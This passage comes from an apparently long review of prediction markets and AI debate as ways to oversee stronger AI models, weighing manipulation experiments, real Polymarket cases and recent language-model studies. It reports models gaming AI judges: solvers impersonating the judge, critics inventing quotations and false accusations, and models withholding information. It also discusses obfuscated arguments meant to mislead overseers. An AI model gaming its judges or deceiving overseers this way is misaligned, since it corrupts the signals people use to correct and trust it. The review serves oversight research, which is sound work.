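They repeated the test in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. This time they moved prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices in the "yes" group stayed above those in the "no" group on each of the six days with complete data. Other traders may have corrected these pushes faster, but the sample was too small to be sure.

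### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Who moved the price | What the other traders knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, Oprea and Porter | Traders who always wanted it higher | Jointly, the exact value | Manipulation failed |
| Oprea and colleagues | Traders with a target unrelated to the truth | Clues right two times in three | Observers did no worse |
| Deck and colleagues | One trader who knew the truth and held a third of the cash | Clues right two times in three | Prices lost their information |
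| Rasooly and Rozzi | Experimenters, once, in a random direction | Public information about future events | Over half of the push remained after 60 days |

Traders will reverse a push to the price if they have good reason to think the new price is wrong. Hanson's traders had good reason because they collectively knew the answer and knew what the manipulators wanted. On Manifold, nobody knew the answer, and the bettor might have known something the other traders didn't. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market of 11 traders with differing opinions, who reversed only about 40% of a push from 0.50 to 0.55. When the simulated traders adopted the market price as their own belief, they didn't reverse any of the push.

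An earlier experiment by Camerer shows how much it helps when traders agree on what prices should be. He placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and their effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Cancelling the bets directly removed some of the distortion, but Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that bettors also probably agreed on roughly what the odds should be, because races are frequent and similar. Traders pricing an unfamiliar argument from a stronger AI would have little to agree on. If they know that the other trader is the stronger model, they also have good reason to follow its trades.

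Correcting a small error pays very little. Under Hanson's logarithmic rule with b set to 100, a trader who is sure that the right price is 0.50 can expect to earn about 51 by correcting a price of 0.90, but only 0.50 by correcting one of 0.55. Manifold uses a different formula, but small corrections also pay little there. A five-point error can still matter, because it is larger than the widest gap that Barnes and Christiano found between honest and dishonest claims at the bottom of their argument trees.

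A market with more money in it can still be manipulated. Deck and colleagues' manipulators increased trading volume while making the price useless. Rasooly and Rozzi expect that a push of the same size might last longer in a very large market, because reversing it would cost more and an expensive trade looks better informed, but they did not test this. AI traders would at least remove inattention as a cause of slow correction on Manifold, since a developer can make them check each price whenever it moves.

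In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), participants acting as managers used market prices to help them make decisions. When the market contained manipulators, the managers made too little use of the information that prices still held. They also made worse decisions when they merely suspected manipulation and there was none. A judge who has heard that AI traders may be deceptive could likewise ignore a correct price.

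### Markets on whether scientific findings replicate

Most prediction markets are about events that will happen anyway, such as elections. Replication markets are closer to oversight, because traders price a claim that somebody must work to check. *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) describes markets on 44 published psychology studies that other teams were repeating. These markets were thin, with fewer than a hundred researchers trading money provided by the organisers.

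The teams finished 41 of the replications, and 16 succeeded. If a final price above 0.50 counts as predicting success and one below as predicting failure, the market was right about 29 of the 41, or 71%. Predicting that every replication would fail would have been right 25 times, or 61%, though nobody knew in advance that so many would fail.

Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) combined four such projects in *Predicting replicability* and found that markets correctly predicted 73% of 103 replications. The correlation with outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for the average answer in surveys of researchers, so trading added little to asking people what they thought.

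These traders had clues about which findings were reliable, since a psychologist can notice a small sample or an implausible hypothesis. Gordon and colleagues also found that the strength of the original statistical evidence was related to whether a finding replicated. The steps of an obfuscated argument may offer no such clues. The results therefore suggest that a market could rank ordinary AI-written research by reliability, but not that it could find a deliberately hidden flaw.

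Each market could settle only after a team had repeated the study. Three replications were unfinished, so shares in those markets had no result to pay out on. Even a finished replication does not settle whether the finding is true, because it can repeat the original experiment's mistake or miss a real effect by chance. An overseer who used such markets for AI-written arguments would likewise need full checks of some of those arguments.

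### Traders who change the outcome or the record

In the experiments on manipulation, traders could change the price of a share but not its payout. In large commercial markets, traders may be able to affect the payout too. On 15 April 2026, a user of the betting site Polymarket bet $119 that the temperature in Paris would pass the equivalent of 64 degrees Fahrenheit and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport had recorded a sudden temperature spike that no other station in the area showed. Local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, and other bettors guessed that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. The French weather service complained to the police about possible tampering.

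Those figures imply that the user paid about half a cent for each share that later paid a dollar. Hubinger's formula for a trader who can change an outcome gives the highest return when the market price implies that the outcome is almost impossible. Even a correct price therefore offers no protection, because the lower it is, the more the trader earns by making the outcome happen. NPR reported in April that the police were still investigating. Polymarket responded by switching to a sensor at another Paris airport.

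A person can also bet on their own behaviour. Law360's *CFTC Fines George Santos Over Prediction Market Trades* reports that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission ordered the former congressman George Santos to pay $35,000 to settle claims that he manipulated a market on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address. The agency has also warned market operators that bets on whether someone will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event carry a heightened risk of manipulation (Law360, *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*). An AI trader would have a similar opportunity to manipulate a market if it could buy shares in a claim about its own future behaviour, such as "this model will pass its next safety test".

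*Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that US law offers a remedy on regulated exchanges, where event contracts fall under the Commodity Exchange Act. The Paris bet was on Polymarket's unregulated overseas exchange. Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) describes two other suspected cases. Researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University raised concerns that traders were manipulating five-minute contracts on the price of Bitcoin, possibly by buying Bitcoin itself. Haaretz reported that an account had bet about $40,000 on Benjamin Netanyahu remaining Israel's prime minister, perhaps more to improve his apparent chances than to make money.

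In the case closest to AI oversight, bettors threatened a journalist to get him to rewrite a story. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian of *The Times of Israel* reported that an Iranian missile had landed on open ground near Beit Shemesh and hurt nobody. Polymarket users had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and his short report became evidence in a dispute over who had won. CTech's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* put the bet at $23 million. Fabian's *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (2026) describes the death threats he received. One message quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie". Others offered bribes. Fabian refused to change the report, and Polymarket blocked the accounts of users who had threatened him.

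Fabian could resist because he had his own evidence about the missile and could easily recognise a threat. A judge in market making may have little evidence beyond what the traders write. An overseer also can't ban persuasion as Polymarket banned the threats, because persuading the judge is the adversary's job. The overseer would have to separate arguments that inform the judge from arguments that mislead, which is the problem the market was supposed to solve.

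None of these experiments let traders influence the person or event that settled their shares. Deck and colleagues came closest, because their manipulators earned money by misleading forecasters, but the shares still paid according to the true outcome. An honest trader who held on to the right shares got paid even if the forecasters were fooled. If the inexperienced forecasters' bets had settled the shares, traders who backed the truth would have tended to lose money.

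## Experiments with language models

Tests of market making itself have used language models in place of people. Holmes showed in 2024 that openly available models could play the two roles, but didn't measure whether the scheme made answers more accurate. Later experiments measured accuracy, almost always on questions with known answers.

### Market making without training

Gho and colleagues prompted two copies of the same model to act as predictor and adversary. The predictor gave an answer, its reasoning and a probability, and answered again after each of the adversary's arguments. The exchange ended after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. Gho and colleagues then compared the accuracy of the predictor's first and last answers.

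This version had no judge, so the predictor gave its own opinion instead of forecasting a judge's. Neither model was trained for this experiment, so neither could learn from being right or wrong. The stopping rule was also loose enough to count probabilities of 0.42, 0.51 and 0.60 as stable, although the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

The experiments used 16 models from three families and five sets of questions. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, Scruples contains dilemmas from online advice forums, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests everyday knowledge. The other two sets come from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

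| Questions | Qwen3 (7 models) | GPT (5 models) | Llama 3 (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +6.08 | +2.74 | +5.00 |
| Scruples | +6.05 | +1.19 | +1.14 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +6.67 | +0.99 | +0.89 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | +6.05 | +1.77 | +0.66 |
| ETHICS, justice | +9.99 | −1.00 | −0.86 |

The figure of −1.00 for GPT seems to be a slip. The five models' scores average −0.31, and leaving out GPT-4.1 nano gives −1.00.

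Results varied widely around these averages, and accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Llama's gain on TruthfulQA came mostly from the 70-billion-parameter model, which improved by 17 points, while the other three improved by an average of one. Medium-sized models often gained most. On the justice questions, for example, Qwen3 improved by 20 points at 14 billion parameters and by 0.4 at 235 billion. Gho and colleagues suggest that larger models have less room to improve because their first answers are better. That would limit the method's value for overseeing the strongest models, although the largest Qwen3 model gained 13 points on Scruples.

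Comparing a model's last answer with its first also can't show whether the arguments helped or whether the model just benefited from several attempts.

Gho and colleagues write that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate. This is the best case, and the main text doesn't give the scores, models or debate rules behind it. They conclude more cautiously that market making was equal or better in overall accuracy, though debate sometimes produced larger relative gains. If debate gained more but finished lower, it must have started from worse answers, so some of the difference in final accuracy would come from those starting answers rather than the method.

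They also assumed that both models would act in good faith, although they recognised that an adversary told to move the forecast might write deceptive arguments. All the questions were short and had two possible answers, so neither model could hide a flaw in a long argument.

### Hostile traders and hostile debaters

In June 2026 an overlapping group, Begin and colleagues, published a comparison that scored both methods. They gave two-option TruthfulQA questions to ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B. In the market, the copies took turns trading through Hanson's automated market maker for three rounds, and saw the price but not each other's reasons. In the debate, each copy gave an answer with reasons, read what the others had written and answered again. The researchers told hostile copies to work out the correct answer and then bet or argue against it.

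| Honest copies | Hostile copies | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

A single copy working alone was right 70.2% of the time. Debate beat that only when nine of the ten copies were honest, and the market in this table never did. The market's lead over debate is clear with nine hostile copies but within the margin of error with eight.

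Begin and colleagues think debate did worse against a hostile majority because misleading arguments spread faster than anyone could correct them. In the market, a hostile copy could influence the outcome only by paying to move the price, and each further move cost more. This is some evidence for using prices, but the market had an important advantage. Its shares paid out according to the answer key, and the copies kept their winnings from one question to the next, so money moved towards copies that had been right. The debate had no judge or reward for winning, so it was closer to a group discussion than to the scheme Irving and colleagues proposed.

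Another result overstates how well markets withstand hostile traders. When hostile copies skipped any trade in which the true answer was already priced above 0.65, accuracy with nine hostile copies rose from 58.4% to 75.2%. Begin and colleagues describe this as adversaries deterring themselves, but the software forced the skips using the answer key, whereas a real adversary would know only which answer it believed to be true. The software stopped hostile trades when the price was right and let them continue when it was wrong, which probably explains how a market with nine hostile traders could do better than one with nine honest ones.

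### Combining clues through a price

Galanis ran markets in which groups of three models traded on whether a company's profits would exceed a million. The answer depended on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in a certain country would pass a million. Each model had £1,000 and traded one, two or three times. Twelve teams, drawn from eight models, traded in 3,500 markets in January 2026.

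In the easiest version, each trader knows one fact and the answer is "yes" if at least two of the three facts are "yes". Suppose all three are. The first trader sees one "yes" and moves the price to 0.75. The second infers what the first saw, adds its own "yes" and moves the price to 1.

In the hardest version, each trader knows all but one of the three facts, a different one is missing for each trader, and the answer is "yes" only if exactly two facts are "yes". Call the facts A, B and C, and suppose again that all three are "yes". The first trader knows B and C but not whether A is also "yes", so it sets the price at 0.50. It would have set the price at 0 if B and C had both been "no", so everyone now knows that at least one of B and C is "yes". The second trader knows A and C and also leaves the price at 0.50. The third trader knows A and B. It should reason that if C were "no", the second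 trader would have inferred from the first price that B was "yes" and moved the price to 1. So C must be "yes" too, and the right price is 0.

The median price of the correct outcome was almost 1 in the two easiest versions, 0.73 in the third and 0.50 in the hardest. In theory, fully rational traders would reach the right price in all four. In April Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better on the three easier versions, but on the hardest only 17% of their markets finished within 0.1 of the right price, compared with 19% in January. On that version, the share of markets that finished with a high price on the wrong outcome fell from 30% to 10%, and the share that finished near 0.50 rose from 38% to 66%. That is an improvement for an overseer, because a price of 0.50 at least doesn't point to the wrong answer.

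Letting the traders post public comments made no significant difference to accuracy, even though a truthful exchange of clues would have settled every question. The experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small average effect. One likely reason for the null result is that the models held information back. Their private notes averaged 84 words, while their public comments averaged 40.

Telling the models to maximise profit over the whole market, instead of in the current round, didn't significantly change accuracy either, though Galanis could rule out only a large effect. The models also showed little sign of planning. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, and the models revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9 even when they knew that the market would last nine. The first two traders did not become more open on their own last turns, when honesty would not have reduced their profit.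 Hubinger's scheme needs models that don't plan ahead, but poor planning in today's models doesn't ensure that a more capable model trained for profit would also plan poorly.

In all these markets, the traders' combined clues determined the answer. With an obfuscated argument, the traders may be unable to tell which step is false even after pooling everything they know.

### Training a prover and an estimator

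Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not prove that training would find a good estimator. Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train one in *When Debate Fails*. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The main claim in each debate was that a particular option was correct. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 judged the last subclaim in place of a human.

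The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. Guan and Hou trained them for up to 100 rounds, updating the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round, so the prover had at most about 20 updates.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's errors fluctuated throughout, with only hints of improvement early on, and its accuracy stayed at about 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters had similar problems, and 120 rounds with the larger one took four days. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, although it was given the passage.

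The training differed from the theory in several ways. Instead of training the estimator on its losses to the prover, Guan and Hou had it minimise the Brier score,

(y − p)²,

where p is its probability for a subclaim and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. This is a proper scoring rule, so it does reward accuracy. But scoring subclaims one at a time doesn't teach an estimator how their errors are related, so a prover could still exploit it.

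The Brier score also needs a label for every subclaim it covers, whereas the theory needs only one ruling per debate. Guan and Hou describe the ruling on the last subclaim as determining the labels for the claims above it. That would be a serious problem with an obfuscated argument, where the main claim is false but nearly every path ends in a true subclaim, because the estimator would learn to assign high probabilities to claims in the kind of argument it was supposed to resist.

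They also treated stability differently. They had the stand-in judge check the last subclaim several times and took a majority vote. This makes the ruling more reliable, but it doesn't make the argument stable. The prover could write any subclaims, so nothing ensured that the subclaims were relevant.

Guan and Hou call the failures structural and say model size didn't cause them. Their experiment doesn't establish that, and they also list small models, short debates and noisy rulings as likely reasons for the lack of learning. They say the results don't refute the protocol. The prover never became good enough to test the estimator's defences, and none of the tasks had a deliberately hidden flaw. The experiment shows how hard it is to get a useful training signal when small models split up claims in their own words.

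### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Researchers have had more success with larger models and a simpler form of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another model's verdicts provide the reward. One copy of the model wrote a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right. The judge voted eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

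Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. The solver had learned to exploit the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution included remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. Staying near the peak matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

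The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues limited each objection to between 50 and 150 words. With a weaker version of the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply partly compensated for the judge's weakness, although the solver responded with capital letters and accusations of its own.

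In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept the risk that the critic will lie, since developers would keep only the solver's first answer. They worry more that the word limit might prevent the critic from explaining a real but subtle flaw. Obfuscated arguments would make this worse, because a critic that can't point to one bad step may need many words to explain why the whole argument is suspect.

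Wells and others trained debaters in a similar way in 2026. According to Kenton and colleagues, the Wells group's solver became more accurate even as its critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. The solver, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, could already answer many of the questions correctly, and Kenton and colleagues think Wells's group limited how long it could reason for this reason.

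The solver's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose a misled judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The solver still gets more reward on average for being right, but an overseer who relied on the verdicts would reject most of the correct solutions. A price that forecasts such a judge has the same limitation. It could be useful for training but still be far too low to read as the probability that the answer is right.

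The critic in these experiments could gain only by arguing that the solver was wrong, so it had an incentive to attack correct solutions. Hubinger's adversary can argue in either direction, and a trader who finds nothing wrong with a price can choose not to trade. Kenton and colleagues tried something similar by allowing draws, but in preliminary runs this did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worse.

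### How much debate helps the judge

Both debate and market making depend on the judge's accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied this accuracy with 507 human participants and several language models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. The researchers had about half of the judges start with a mistaken view of the topic.

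Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing a single AI argue for one answer did not help. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance.

Combining several people's judgements helped, and a weighted vote reached 65.3%. Discussion among AI judges was riskier, because when all the judges in a group were the same model, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The opposite happened in groups of different models.

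*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debates about code, logic and mathematics helped AI judges more than a single adviser did, if the judge was capable enough. Kenton and colleagues summarise a related finding from the same group that, without training, debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An honest critic facing an obfuscated argument may well have that advantage and still fail to convince the judge.

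### Knowing an answer is wrong and proving it

One of Kenton and colleagues' smaller experiments separates these two abilities. They gave the critic fixed solutions and trained it in two ways, both using the correct answers. One rewarded the critic for saying correctly whether a solution was right, and the other for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned the first task well but improved only slowly on the second, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent.

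The first task resembles trading shares whose payout depends on the true answer, and the second is more like debate. The result supports the idea that a model can price an answer accurately before it can persuade anyone. But the first task needed an answer key, and the solutions were ordinary attempts at math problems, not arguments designed to hide an error.

No published experiment appears to have compared prices with debate on arguments whose flaws are hard to locate. Begin and colleagues came closest to comparing the two directly, but they used short questions about common misconceptions. Guan and Hou propose testing obfuscation with long, branching arguments that contain hidden flaws and have some branches much harder to check than others. They would do this only once the judge rules consistently and the estimator gives accurate probabilities, which their own training did not achieve.
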